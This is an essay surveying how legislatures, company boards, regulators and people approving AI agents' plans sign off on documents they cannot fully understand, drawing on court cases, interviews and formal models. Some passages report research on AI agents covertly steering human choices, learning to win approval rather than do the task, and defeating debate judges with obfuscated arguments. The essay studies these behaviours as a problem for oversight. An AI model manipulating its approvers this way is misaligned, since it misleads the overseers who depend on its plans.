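# How institutions approve documents their decision-makers cannot fully understand

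## What it means to approve a document one cannot fully understand

Legislators, company directors and regulators regularly approve documents that they have not read in full, or could not follow if they did. A merger agreement may rest on valuation methods that few directors know, and a regulator may see a company's description of a technical model but never run the model. More recently, people have also begun to approve plans written by AI systems. In each case, the approver is the person or body whose consent puts the document into effect, and the drafter is the person, organisation or AI system that wrote it and knows more about it. Approval often takes the form of a sign-off, a formal act by someone who is answerable for it.

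### A sale agreed in two hours

On Saturday 20 September 1980, the directors of Trans Union, a listed American company whose main business was leasing railcars, met for about two hours and agreed to sell it for $55 a share. Only two of them had known beforehand what the meeting was for. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chairman and chief executive, described the offer in a twenty-minute talk. The buyer wanted an answer by the next evening. Van Gorkom signed the contract that night at a party he was hosting, though neither he nor any other director had read it. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent.

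The directors received copies of the agreement too late to study it. With more time they could have read it, but none was an investment banker or a trained financial analyst, although four of the outside directors ran companies and a fifth had been dean of a business school. The agreement also did not show where the price came from. Van Gorkom had chosen $55 himself, by working out what a buyer could borrow and repay from the company's cash flow, and had suggested it to the buyer. He told the board neither fact. The court thought that a few reasonable questions to him and to the chief financial officer, Donald Romans, would have revealed how little basis the figure had.

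Decision-makers may lack the time, expertise or access they need to understand a document, and fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, a week's notice would have given the directors more time, but it would not have taught them how to value a railcar business.

Approvers mention lack of time more than any other obstacle. *Don't Be Silly* (Jones 2013) draws on 49 interviews with legislators, staff, officials and journalists around the US Congress and the British and Scottish parliaments. Most of those asked said that members cannot read every bill. The American health insurance law of 2010, for example, ran to 906 pages. Jones defends leaving some bills unread, arguing that members who had to read everything would have less time for the bills they know something about, so on his view the lack of time is partly a result of choosing which bills to focus on.

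Access means being able to see information that a document depends on but does not contain, such as a model's code or a deal's side agreements. Sometimes the drafter lacks it too. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports interviews with ten software practitioners who use coding agents, AI systems that write and change programs with little supervision. One described a plan that could not have worked because the agent had missed a network constraint deep in another team's internal documentation. Reading the plan alone, however carefully, would not have revealed the fault.

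Few writers on the subject say approvers must fully understand a document. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) ties accountability to understanding that fits the person's responsibility, along with access to evidence, authority to decide and a chance to respond. Felder and colleagues propose "justified delegation", which means authorising a particular proposal based on its stated terms and the evidence for them. Either standard seems workable if the approver can see the terms. Trans Union's board would have had trouble meeting either one because the terms left out what mattered most.

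### What approvers use in place of understanding

A safeguard is any arrangement meant to make approval reliable when the approver does not fully understand the document. Most safeguards give the approver something to rely on other than their own understanding, and each of these substitutes depends on conditions that may not hold.

A summary works if its writer knows what would change the approver's mind and is willing to include it. Board papers at Star Entertainment, an Australian casino company, did not meet this condition. Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context* reports that they largely presented a working compliance programme while serious money-laundering risks went unreported, and that the Federal Court of Australia did not accept references in appendices as sufficient disclosure. Directors now also make their own summaries. *Bots in the boardroom*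 (Birchall, 2026) reports that boards use AI to condense their papers, often without a formal policy. According to *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026), the judge in the Star case, *ASIC v Bekier*, did not object to the use of AI but criticised a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on these summaries. An AI summary may help with length, but it cannot restore bad news that management left out of the papers.

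Relying on a trusted colleague's cue works only if the colleague has examined the document and wants roughly what the approver wants. A Conservative member of the British parliament told Jones that he would read the briefing on a bill and talk to frontbench colleagues who knew the subject better. The danger is that everyone relies on someone else and nobody has read the document, as happened at Trans Union. A subtler risk, which Gesser, Juergens and Regner (2026) describe in *Board Oversight of AI*, is that when a board appoints an AI expert, the other directors may defer too much and ask fewer questions.

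A staff analyst, an expert who works for the approver and not for the drafter, needs to be independent as well as skilled. Romans was skilled, but he worked under Van Gorkom, and he told the board that his team had tried in its studies to "search for ways to justify a price". With an outside certificate, such as an auditor's opinion or a banker's opinion that a price is fair, someone with a reputation to protect does the checking. The certificate helps only if the certifier examined the right question and would lose something by being wrong, which is doubtful where the drafter chooses and pays the certifier. Trans Union's board had no banker's opinion, and its lawyer advised that the law did not require one.

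Procedures such as notice periods, hearings and recorded votes work if at least one step could have stopped the document. Adversarial review, in which someone has the task or the motive to argue against approval, is a procedure meant to make that possible. An institution is rubber-stamping when it approves a document without any check that could have led to refusal, even if it follows every formality. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that the European Union's AI Act carries this risk because its procedural duties could turn directors' oversight into a formal exercise divorced from substantive judgment.

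An approver can also wait for results before judging a document. This works only if a bad document would fail the test and the result would arrive before the harm. Van Gorkom assured his board that a ninety-day market test would show whether $55 a share was fair, but under the terms he described, the company could not solicit rival offers and could give rival bidders only published information. Under those terms, the lack of a better bid would be little evidence that the price was fair.

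The power to reverse an approval is useful only if somebody watches the outcome and the decision remains easy to undo. Legislatures sometimes provide for reversal through a sunset clause, which ends a law or permission on a set date unless someone renews it. People also commonly rely on reversal informally. Half of the practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One of them later estimated that reading a skipped section would have saved thirty minutes during deployment, a small loss that would have been larger for a merger.

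### The two errors

An approver can go wrong by approving a bad document or by refusing a good one. Trans Union's directors faced both risks. The offer was well above the market price of about $38 a share, and their lawyer warned that they might be sued if they rejected it. The court condemned how they decided without first settling what the shares were worth.

Approvals of bad documents are better recorded than refusals of good ones, because an approved document takes effect. When it causes financial losses or injuries, people sue and an inquiry collects the papers. A refused document leaves nothing comparable to examine, and the people who would have gained from it often never learn of it. Rejected bidders and drug manufacturers are exceptions, because they know what they lost and can afford to complain. Still, anyone who learns about safeguards mainly from disasters will tend to favour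 those that produce more refusals, whether or not the refusals are right.

One way to test approvers is to give them documents whose quality the tester already knows. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests that AI companies seed flawed proposals among real ones and measure how many the human approvers override. Someone who refuses everything would score perfectly on that measure, so a fair test also needs proposals known to be sound. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends watching for officials who never override an AI recommendation, or who approve faster than anyone could check. Approving that fast is strong evidence that an official isn't reviewing the recommendations, but never overriding them is weaker evidence, because a very accurate system would produce the same record.

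### Who drafts, who approves, who answers

In a legislature, professional drafters, government departments and committee staff write most of the text, and elected members approve it by vote. Members answer to voters, who judge them on a whole term and rarely on a single clause. Jones points out that neither the US Constitution nor the rules of the House and Senate require members to read or understand a bill before voting on it.

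In a company, executives and their advisers prepare the document and the directors approve it. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen and Heide, 2026) describes directors as serving part-time, meeting periodically and relying heavily on what management gives them. They seldom pay damages for a lack of care. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* calls *Van Gorkom* the one case in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors do so. The state's legislature responded by letting companies waive such damages in their charters, and most now do. In the Star case, the court held responsible the executives who controlled the information. The law firm Ashurst reports that the regulator failed to prove any part of its case against the non-executive directors, while the court made serious findings against the former chief executive and the former general counsel. *ASIC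 v Bekier* (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026) records that the two received penalties of A$700,000 and A$400,000 and disqualifications of six and seven years. The general counsel has appealed, according to *Top casino lawyer challenges findings on disclosure duties* (Neilson, 2026).

When a regulator approves a document, the applicant drafts it and agency officials consent to it. The applicant may be a manufacturer submitting a technical file, or a bank seeking approval to use its own risk model, called an internal model, to calculate the capital it must hold. If the product or model fails, the firm usually takes the first losses, and customers or taxpayers may take the rest. The officials answer to ministers, legislative committees and courts but hardly ever lose their own money.

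### The directors' right to rely on others

Company law permits directors to approve what they do not fully understand. Section 141(e) of the Delaware General Corporation Law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, or on information and reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects good-faith reliance on outside experts, if the company chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes that the matter is within their competence.

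Delaware law protects directors who rely on an expert's report, even if they haven't checked it independently or mastered its substance, according to *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (Rokas, 2018). They lose this protection if they consciously disregard their duties, learn that the advice is wrong, or accept only the opinions that suit them. Australian law is stricter. JD Supra's *The Star Decision* reports the judge's view that reliance on management is generally reasonable unless the director knows, or should have known, something that suggests otherwise.

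The defence failed in *Van Gorkom* because the court found no report the directors could rely on. Van Gorkom had never seen the agreement he was describing, and Romans had not tried to value the company. The court said the statute requires "good faith, not blind, reliance", and the difference seems to be whether somebody in the chain did the work. This test is hard to apply to AI output. An undated law-firm article on Mondaq argues that an AI system is not a "person" in the statute's sense, so directors must rely on the people who checked its output. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) adds that directors need not understand the inner workings of a machine-learning model, so long as they make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise it. Both are lawyers' readings of the statute, and neither is based on a ruling about a board that relied on AI.

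### How AI-generated plans compare

An execution plan is the list of proposed steps an AI system shows a person before it acts. The person who approves the plan faces the same obstacles as a director and relies on the same substitutes. Approval can go wrong through overreliance, which is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or through automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking.

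The most obvious differences are volume and speed. A board approves a few mergers in a decade, while a developer may face dozens of requests in a day. A practitioner in Felder and colleagues' study said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest and slowest form of human control, one that becomes rubber-stamping as the number of cases rises. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, notes that several coding agents still ask people to approve commands whose consequences they cannot realistically assess in the time available.

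Readers of human work often treat a muddled paragraph as a hint of muddled thinking. Fluent AI prose takes away that warning sign, because an AI system can write smoothly about a premise it never checked. Lumbroso is more worried about explanations whose function is to win approval. He writes that an agent that has learned what its supervisor accepts "has learned the supervisor, not the task". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites a trial in which people chose an option 86% of the time when their AI agent had a covert assignment to favour it. The figure shows the agent's influence only when compared with how often people would have chosen that option unprompted.

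A board has some reason to trust what executives write, because executives can lose money and the right to manage companies, as those at Star did. An AI system has no career to lose, and its developer's reputation rests on millions of plans and hardly on any single one. Responsibility therefore falls on the person who signs, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that naming such a person is not enough unless he or she can exercise real control.

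In one respect, an AI drafter is easier to check than a human one, because a reviewer can repeat the request with one fact changed and see whether the plan changes. Few finance directors would accept being tested this way. Lumbroso proposes a standard based on this test, in which every consequential choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it, stated so that a third party can test it.

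### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models use mathematics to work out what follows from assumptions about the knowledge and motives of a drafter and a less-informed approver. They can show why a safeguard might work or backfire, but not how often the assumptions hold. Interviews and surveys show what approvers believe they do, though people may flatter themselves or forget. Minutes don't rely on later recollection, but they omit things. For example, Trans Union's directors later claimed to have reserved the right to accept a better offer, which the minutes did not mention.

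Inquiries, such as those that followed the collapse of Enron, use documents and testimony that no scholar could obtain. But they begin from a known failure, so they are biased by hindsight and reveal little about cases where decision-makers rightly refused approval or where weak procedures happened to do no harm. The same goes for journalists' accounts of contested approvals like the 2025 US budget bill.

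The effect of a safeguard is easier to measure when chance, or an event outside the approvers' control, decides who gets it. Field and natural experiments with legislators meet this condition, but they usually measure something narrower than the quality of a decision, such as whether a legislator used a piece of research. Statistical studies of regulators' approvals and of expiring laws cover far more cases, but regulators may look hardest at applicants they already distrust. A raw comparison would then make close scrutiny look harmful.

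In laboratory experiments, researchers know which documents are bad, so they can count how often participants approve bad documents and reject good ones. But the participants risk little and may never have approved similar documents before. Records of AI systems in use cover real work at its actual volume, and often come from the companies that sell the systems. These records can show how often and how quickly people approve plans, but much less often show whether the plans deserved approval.

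## Formal models of approval by a less informed decision-maker

Suppose an approver receives 1,000 documents, and 100 of them are bad. If review catches 30 of the bad ones and refuses no good ones, the approver passes 970 documents, 70 of them bad. About 7.2% of the approved documents are bad, compared with 10% without review. In formal models like this one, a small change to the assumptions can reverse the result.

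### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer who also catches 30% of bad documents, independently of the first, stops 21 of the remaining 70. About 5.2% of approved documents are then bad. Bringing the share below 1% would take seven such reviewers in total. Even a conscientious second reviewer stops no more bad documents if he or she misses the same ones as the first.

Most pairs of reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that half of the bad documents contain a fault that each reviewer has an independent 60% chance of catching, and the other half contain a fault that no reviewer can see. Each reviewer still catches 30% of all bad documents. But two of them leave 6.1% of approved documents bad, and even an unlimited number would leave 5.3%, slightly more than two fully independent reviewers would. An institution that knows only its reviewers' catch rates cannot tell these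 cases apart, so it has to compare which documents each reviewer missed.

AI systems that write or review documents may share blind spots. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss plans to have AI agents do the research meant to make later AI systems safe. They argue that these agents' errors will be more alike than people's, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying network. They also argue that training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. If that is right, a catch rate measured on human-written documents overstates the share of errors the same reviewer would catch in AI-written ones. They do not measure how strongly the errors are correlated.

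Reviewers also refuse good documents. If each of two independent reviewers wrongly refuses 5% of the good ones, requiring both to approve cuts the number of bad documents approved from 70 to 49 but raises the number of good ones refused from 45 to about 88. The second reviewer is worth having only if approving a bad document does more than about twice as much harm as refusing a good one. If approval from either reviewer were enough, only two good documents would be refused, but 91 bad ones would be approved.

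These calculations all treat a reviewer's standards as fixed. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) point out in *Accept or Reject?* that Sah and Stiglitz made the same simplification in their 1986 work on how to arrange reviewers. In the 2014 model, a reviewer who favours approval becomes less cautious when a second person must also agree, because a yes vote takes effect only if the other person has also seen something good. Adding a reviewer can therefore lower the first one's catch rate.

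### Advice from an interested expert

Often only the drafter knows enough to review the document. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a better-informed person will reveal to a decision-maker with different interests. Economists call this cheap talk, because the expert can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot check it.

In the lecture slides *Module 4*, Jiang (2025) solves the simplest version, known as the uniform-quadratic case. For example, a board must decide how much to invest, and every figure from zero to $100 million is equally likely to be the right one. The manager knows the right figure but would like to spend $5 million more. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen figure and the one it wants. The conflict of interest, b, is $5 million out of $100 million, or 1/20.

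If the board believed any exact figure the manager named, the manager would add five million. The board would expect this and subtract five, so the manager would add ten, and exact figures would soon convey no information. Broad ranges can still be believable. With b at 1/20, the manager can credibly say that the right figure is below $13.3 million, between $13.3 million and $46.7 million, or higher. The board responds with the midpoint of the range, which is $6.7 million, $30 million or $73.3 million. A manager whose true figure is $13.3 million wants $18.3 million, which is halfway between the board's first two responses, so he likes them equally. Below that boundary he prefers the lower of the two, and above it the higher.

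The same condition holds at every boundary, so each range is 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest range has width w, then N ranges have a total width of Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, the number of distinct messages is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. For b = 1/20, 2N(N − 1)b is 0.6 when N is three and 1.2 when N is four, so the limit is three messages. Once b reaches 1/4, only one message is left, so the board learns nothing from it.

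Even three vague messages reduce the board's typical error (the square root of the average squared miss) from $28.9 million without advice to $12.6 million. Both the board and the manager would be better off if the board could trust him to report exact figures. The theorem behind this is correct, but its published proof contained incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021) supplied a sound proof in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, nearly four decades after the journal accepted the original.

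The result assumes that the board knows the size of the manager's bias and cannot commit in advance to a response. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, adds that there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the expert's messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. The three-message outcome therefore also assumes that the two sides settle on the most informative equilibrium.

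If the board could bind itself to accept whatever figure the manager chose, it would always be wrong by exactly $5 million, much less than $12.6 million. In this example, giving up control is better whenever the manager's bias is below about $28.9 million. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proved more generally that a decision-maker does better to delegate than to ask for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her own uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off. Still, the board has to know that the bias is small, because once it has given up control it cannot limit the damage if it is wrong.

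#### When the only answers are yes and no

A board can choose any investment figure, but most approvals are a choice between yes and no. Garfagnini and colleagues show that this changes the comparison. If half of all projects are good, an approver who gains 1 from a good project and loses 2 from a bad one would refuse everything without advice. In one version of their model, a neutral adviser with imperfect information would recommend 56% of the good projects and 11% of the bad ones, and following that advice would gain her an average of about 0.17 per project. An adviser who shares her gains and losses, but also earns a private bonus of 1 from each good project that goes ahead, would recommend 75% of the good ones and 25% of the bad ones. She should still follow every recommendation, but her average gain would fall to 0.125 per project. If the bonus rises above 3, she should refuse everything.

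As long as the bonus is below that limit, asking for advice and handing over the decision lead to the same outcome. An approver who has never overruled her adviser may therefore be acting sensibly, provided that the adviser holds some projects back. If most projects are good enough to approve without advice, she should follow the adviser however biased he is, because a warning from someone so keen on approval is strong evidence. These results apply to an approver with no information of her own. When she has some, Garfagnini and colleagues find that she does better to hear the advice and make the decision herself.

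When a drafter wants approval whatever the proposal's quality, praise for a single proposal isn't credible, but a comparison of two proposals can be. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. If the seller says which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds, and both sides gain. An approver might likewise learn more by asking a drafter to rank two plans than by asking whether one plan is sound. The result requires that the seller not care which good is sold, and Wolitzky doubts that it would survive even a slight preference.

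### Formal and real authority

In Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the approver chooses how much effort to put into becoming informed, whereas the models above treat her ignorance as fixed. The paper distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An approver can have formal authority without real authority.

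In their model, the approver learns what each possible project is worth with probability E, and the drafter does so with probability e. If the approver is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the drafter is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because she has no better alternative. It is worth αB to her on average, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests match. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

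EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose that B is 100, α is 0.6, and E and e are both 0.5. The approver's expected payoff is 65, and the drafter decides in 25% of cases. Her workload then grows, and E falls to 0.2. If the rules and the drafter's effort stay the same, he decides in 40% of cases and her expected payoff drops to 44.

Aghion and Tirole add that a drafter who expects fewer refusals has more reason to look for good projects. If overload raises the drafter's effort e to 0.8, the drafter decides in 64% of cases and the approver's payoff recovers from 44 to 58.4, still below the 65 it was before the overload. If their interests are closer, with α at 0.9, the approver's payoff rises from 72.5 before the overload to 77.6 after it. These gains come entirely from the drafter's extra effort, so an AI system whose work does not depend on how often people overrule it would not provide them. In the first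 example, the approver's payoff would stay at 44.

Whether closer checking helps depends on what the approver is checking for. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, where both sides know beforehand what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement or tax evasion. More checking improves behaviour in those models, but in theirs the right project is unknown until somebody looks for it, and more checking discourages the search. Many real approvals involve both problems. Executives proposing a merger, for example, have to search for a good buyer and also have an opportunity to favour themselves.

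The claim that an uninformed approver has no real power depends on an assumption, which Aghion and Tirole state in a footnote, that she prefers any project the drafter might propose to no project. If one of those projects would harm her, and the drafter can prove that he is proposing a different one, she can refuse to approve it until he does. She can then use her veto to get information from him. Trans Union's directors could have used their vetoes this way by declining to vote until somebody showed them a valuation.

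Drafters do not always want an informed approver. Aghion and Tirole consider a drafter who holds information that would make the approver's investigation easier. He shares it only if β is greater than e, where β is the share of his best possible benefit that he can expect if the approver chooses her favourite project, and e is his own chance of finding a project he likes. A well-informed drafter whose interests differ from the approver's therefore benefits, without having to lie, when a document is hard to check.

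### Why a legislature might give up the right to amend

Legislatures sometimes agree to vote on a committee's bill without being able to change it. This is puzzling because the members who lose the right to amend are usually the ones who approve the procedure. The US House of Representatives moved toward such procedures in the late nineteenth century, and in each of the three years after 1876 it passed major bills under motions that allowed neither amendments nor debate.

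*Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel 1987) models a legislature in which nobody knows at first what a policy will lead to, but a committee can put effort into finding out. Under an open rule, the full legislature may replace the committee's bill with anything it likes. The committee expects this, so it writes a bill that reveals only part of what it knows, and the legislature amends the bill while still knowing little about the policy's consequences. Because the committee's knowledge has little effect on the final law, the committee often decides that acquiring it isn't worth the effort.

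Under a closed rule, the legislature can only accept the bill or keep the existing law. This gives the committee more influence and therefore more reason to study the subject, and its bill also reveals more about what it has learned. But the committee may use its influence to move the law toward its own preferences. Gilligan and Krehbiel find that the better information often outweighs this loss, provided that the committee's preferences are not too far from the legislature's and that expertise is not too hard to acquire. The legislature can also improve its information by choosing committee members with views closer to its own, or by making research easier for them, which is one thing staff analysts do.

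Members' power to reject a bill limits the committee only if they can tolerate keeping the existing law. When a budget is about to run out, members may prefer almost any bill to no bill, so a closed rule, which bars amendments, gives the committee a great deal of freedom.

*Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (Krishna and Morgan 2001) shows that the choice of rule also depends on the make-up of the committee. If its members lean in different directions, an open rule can bring out all of their information, while a closed rule always loses some. If they lean the same way, the closed rule does better. The argument for a closed rule also assumes that a legislature can use what the committee has learned to write a different law. Sometimes that knowledge is useful only for carrying out the committee's own bill. An open rule may then make the committee work harder, because it has to win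 over the legislature with a better bill.

### Opposed advocates

Cheap talk models assume that nobody can check what the expert says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts them with models in which an informed person can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. Suppose a supplier can show or hide a test certificate but cannot forge one. If the buyer assumes that silent suppliers have average scores, those with above-average scores will show their certificates. The average among the silent suppliers then falls, so more of them come forward, until only those with the worst score stay silent. A buyer who assumes that silence means the worst possible score therefore learns every supplier's score without an opponent's help.

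This works only if the buyer knows that the certificate exists and is suspicious when it is missing. Many approvers don't know what to ask for, but an opposing advocate can make up for that. If every relevant fact helps one side or the other, somebody always has a reason to produce it, and an ignorant judge can learn all the facts by listening to both sides. However, the advocates must have the facts, the judge must be able to follow each one as it comes up, and the advocates must disagree about the point in question. At Trans Union, the buyer and the chief executive both wanted the sale, so an argument between them probably wouldn't have revealed where the $55 came from.

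Advocates may also look harder for evidence than a neutral investigator would. Suppose investigators earn a reward only when their findings change a decision. Strong evidence on both sides cancels out and earns a neutral investigator nothing, so after the first discovery they have a reason to stop looking or to hide something. Two advocates, each rewarded for winning, both have a reason to keep looking. They have an equally strong reason to hide evidence that hurts their own side, so the arrangement depends on the opponent being able to find it.

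When claims cannot be verified, a decision-maker can compare the answers of two experts, acting on what they say if they agree and doing something both dislike if they disagree. Wolitzky shows that this threat can make complete honesty an equilibrium, though he notes that it may be unrealistic to assume a response bad enough for both experts. The experts must also observe the same thing, or honest experts will contradict each other and be punished for it. Lu (2017) studied several biased experts whose observations may contain errors, and required the outcome to hold under a wide range of beliefs about those errors. Full honesty is then no longer an equilibrium, and the experts report only vague ranges, as a single expert would. In that case, the decision-maker does best to consult experts with small, opposing biases.

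### Debate between AI systems

AI debate is meant to help a judge decide questions whose answers the judge could not evaluate alone. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which of them is right. Developers could use these verdicts to train the systems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) credits the proposal to Irving and colleagues in 2018.

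Debate rests on the hope that judging a dispute takes less skill than answering the original question. If a plan depends on a chain of 100 steps and one of them is false, the honest debater says which half of the chain contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After at most seven rounds only one step is left, which the judge checks. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole plan, but must be able to judge a single step correctly, and the honest debater must know where the error is.

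A dishonest debater can attack the second requirement with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can find. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to name the faulty step, so a judge who waits for a refutation will never hear one. If the argument has 100 steps and one mistake, a judge who checks a single step at random has a 1% chance of finding it. A finance director might get a bad valuation past a board in the same way, by spreading a weak assumption across a large spreadsheet.

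Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability instead of finding the false one. To win, the prover must show that particular estimates are wrong, and the debate can continue the same way on one of the smaller claims. If the prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, the long argument no longer gives it an advantage.

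This reply works only if the conclusion is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't reverse it. Suppose, for example, that a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps all being true. If each step is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%. If each is 99.9% likely, the chance is about 90%. Few estimators could reliably tell 99% from 99.9%, so such an argument would leave the judge uncertain even if both systems did their best. An argument with several separate lines of support would have less of this problem, as long as the lines really are separate. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing debate methods can handle evidence whose uncertainties are correlated, which brings back the problem of the second reviewer.

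Debate also needs a judge whose mistakes the debaters cannot exploit. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that dishonest debaters could win if the judge errs in systematic ways. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' study became more accurate after reading debates, but an AI system trained for a long time to win debates would have many more chances to learn what persuades people.

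### What a sunset clause is worth

The other models concern what an approver can learn before deciding. With a sunset clause, the approver decides again after seeing some results. The clause's value is the benefit of deciding again with more information, minus the cost of the review.

Suppose that a legislature gives a new law a 70% chance of being good, and that the future has two periods, a trial and everything after it. In each period, a good law brings a benefit of 10 and a bad one does harm of 15. The expected value is 2.5 per period, so approving the law permanently is worth 5. With a sunset clause and a review that always detects a bad law, the legislature keeps the law if it is good and lets it lapse if it is bad. This raises the expected value of the second period from 2.5 to 7. The gain of 4.5 is the 30% chance of a bad law multiplied by the harm avoided. If the review takes 1 unit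 of benefit to carry out, the clause adds 3.5 overall.

Less reliable reviews are worth much less:

| Quality of the review | Harm avoided | Benefits lost | Cost | Net value of the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every bad law | 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Catches 30% of bad laws | 1.35 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Catches 30% of bad laws and lets 5% of good ones lapse | 1.35 | 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| Renews every law | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

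These figures compare the clause with a law that nobody will ever reconsider, but a legislature can usually repeal a permanent law. If members would have noticed the failure anyway, and repeal were as easy as letting the law lapse, the clause would add only the burden of a compulsory review. The clause is most useful where repeal is difficult, because it requires the law's supporters to win a vote to keep it, or where nobody would check the results without a deadline. Aghion and Tirole describe a related arrangement in which a drafter may start a project without permission and the approver may stop it later at a cost. The approver stops a project only when the stakes exceed that cost, so less harmful projects continue even after she knows they were mistakes.

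The calculation also assumes that the results arrive before the deadline, that the harm ends when the law does, and that the law works equally well when people know it may expire. The last assumption is doubtful for a tax credit meant to encourage building power stations, since investors need to know the credit will still exist when the station opens.

A sunset clause can also change the first decision. If the law had only a 50% chance of being good, permanent approval would be worth −5 and the legislature should refuse it. With a sunset clause and a perfect review, approval is worth 1.5, so the legislature should accept the law. This makes sense only if the later review is genuine, which can be tested with legislative records but not with a model. If members approve the law because of the clause and then renew it automatically, the result is worth −6, which is worse than if they had never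 been offered the clause.

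## Interviews, surveys and minutes: what decision-makers read and how often they object

Researchers have interviewed legislators and gone through the minutes of board meetings to find out how much approvers read and how often they object. In a model, by contrast, researchers can assume how well informed an approver is.

### What legislators say they read

Jones held most of his 49 interviews in the summer and autumn of 2009, during the debate over the American health insurance law. Nineteen interviewees were legislators, but only two were members of Congress. Eighteen were journalists, and the other twelve were staff, drafters and officials. He does not explain how he chose them, and he did not put every question to everyone.

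He asked whether legislators have time to read all bills before they vote on them. At Westminster, 14 of the 16 people who answered said no, as did 9 of 14 at the Scottish Parliament and 9 of 10 in Congress. These answers don't show how much goes unread, because a member with time to read nineteen bills in twenty would give the same answer as one with time to read none.

Workload explains only part of this. The Scottish Parliament passes 10 to 20 acts a year, while Congress passes a couple of hundred laws or more in a session, yet most of the people asked in Edinburgh said there wasn't time. The Scottish share was lower, but the difference would have disappeared if three or four people had answered differently. One Scottish journalist thought members had little reason to read a bill once the whips, who manage each party's votes, had told them how to vote.

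Jones also asked whether most legislators fully understand the bills they vote on. Of the ten people at Westminster whose answers he counts, five said legislators usually don't and three said they only sometimes do. Scottish members were more positive, saying their committees give them detailed knowledge of the bills they handle. One of the officials who draft Scottish bills disagreed, saying "the dangerous ones" are those who think they understand.

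These answers are fairly believable where legislators were describing themselves, because the admission makes them look bad. But much of the harshest testimony came from people describing others. A British journalist guessed that most legislators read the title, and a congressional chief of staff said that any member who claimed to read every bill was lying.

### Whether members should have to read

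Volokh (2011), in *A read-the-bill rule for Congress*, argues that reading a bill is part of a legislator's duty. She proposes that members who haven't had time to read the text should vote no or not vote at all. Her main example is the Waxman-Markey climate bill, which the House of Representatives passed by 219 votes to 212 on 26 June 2009. Democratic leaders had replaced the committee's 1,000-page text with a 1,200-page one four days earlier, and they added 300 pages of amendments at 3 a.m. on the day of the vote.

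No complete copy of the Waxman-Markey bill existed when members voted on it. The clerk's office had to lay the amendments beside the draft, and some members' copies still had blanks, including one where the rules on climate derivatives were meant to go. Jones's defence of unread bills, that members can rely on colleagues who know the subject, doesn't apply here, because those colleagues had no finished text to read either.

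Volokh argues that a summary can explain a bill's purpose, but members need the text to know what the bill would require. She accepts that reading alone seldom gives a sophisticated understanding, because a bill lists rules without explaining them. Many bills are even harder to follow because they consist of instructions for editing older laws. According to a Cato Institute post, this is why legislators have staff write summaries. Volokh therefore also wants clearer drafting, and she wants reading bills to be a norm among members, not a legal requirement.

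Jones thinks such a norm would make laws worse, because it would take time from the bills that members know about and encourage them to argue about page counts. He says opponents of the health insurance law concentrated on its length and complexity, and that many Republicans later admitted to supporting some of its main provisions. One Republican Senate candidate said the parts he liked filled 10 of its 2,700 pages. But this remark could equally support Volokh, since somebody has to know the text to pick out those 10 pages.

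Neither of them measures whether laws would be better or worse if members read everything.

Several law professors debated the same proposal in blog posts in 2009, beginning with Post's *Should Lawmakers, Um, Read the Laws They're Voting On?* Post predicted that if members had to read bills, nobody would introduce bills of 1,400 pages. Orin Kerr asked how well members would have to understand a bill, and whether they would also have to read every law it amends. Jonathan Adler replied that members should read whatever they need to understand the change, and should otherwise vote no, because a no vote leaves everyone's legal rights as they were. A no vote usually does leave them unchanged, but not when a budget or a law is about to expire.

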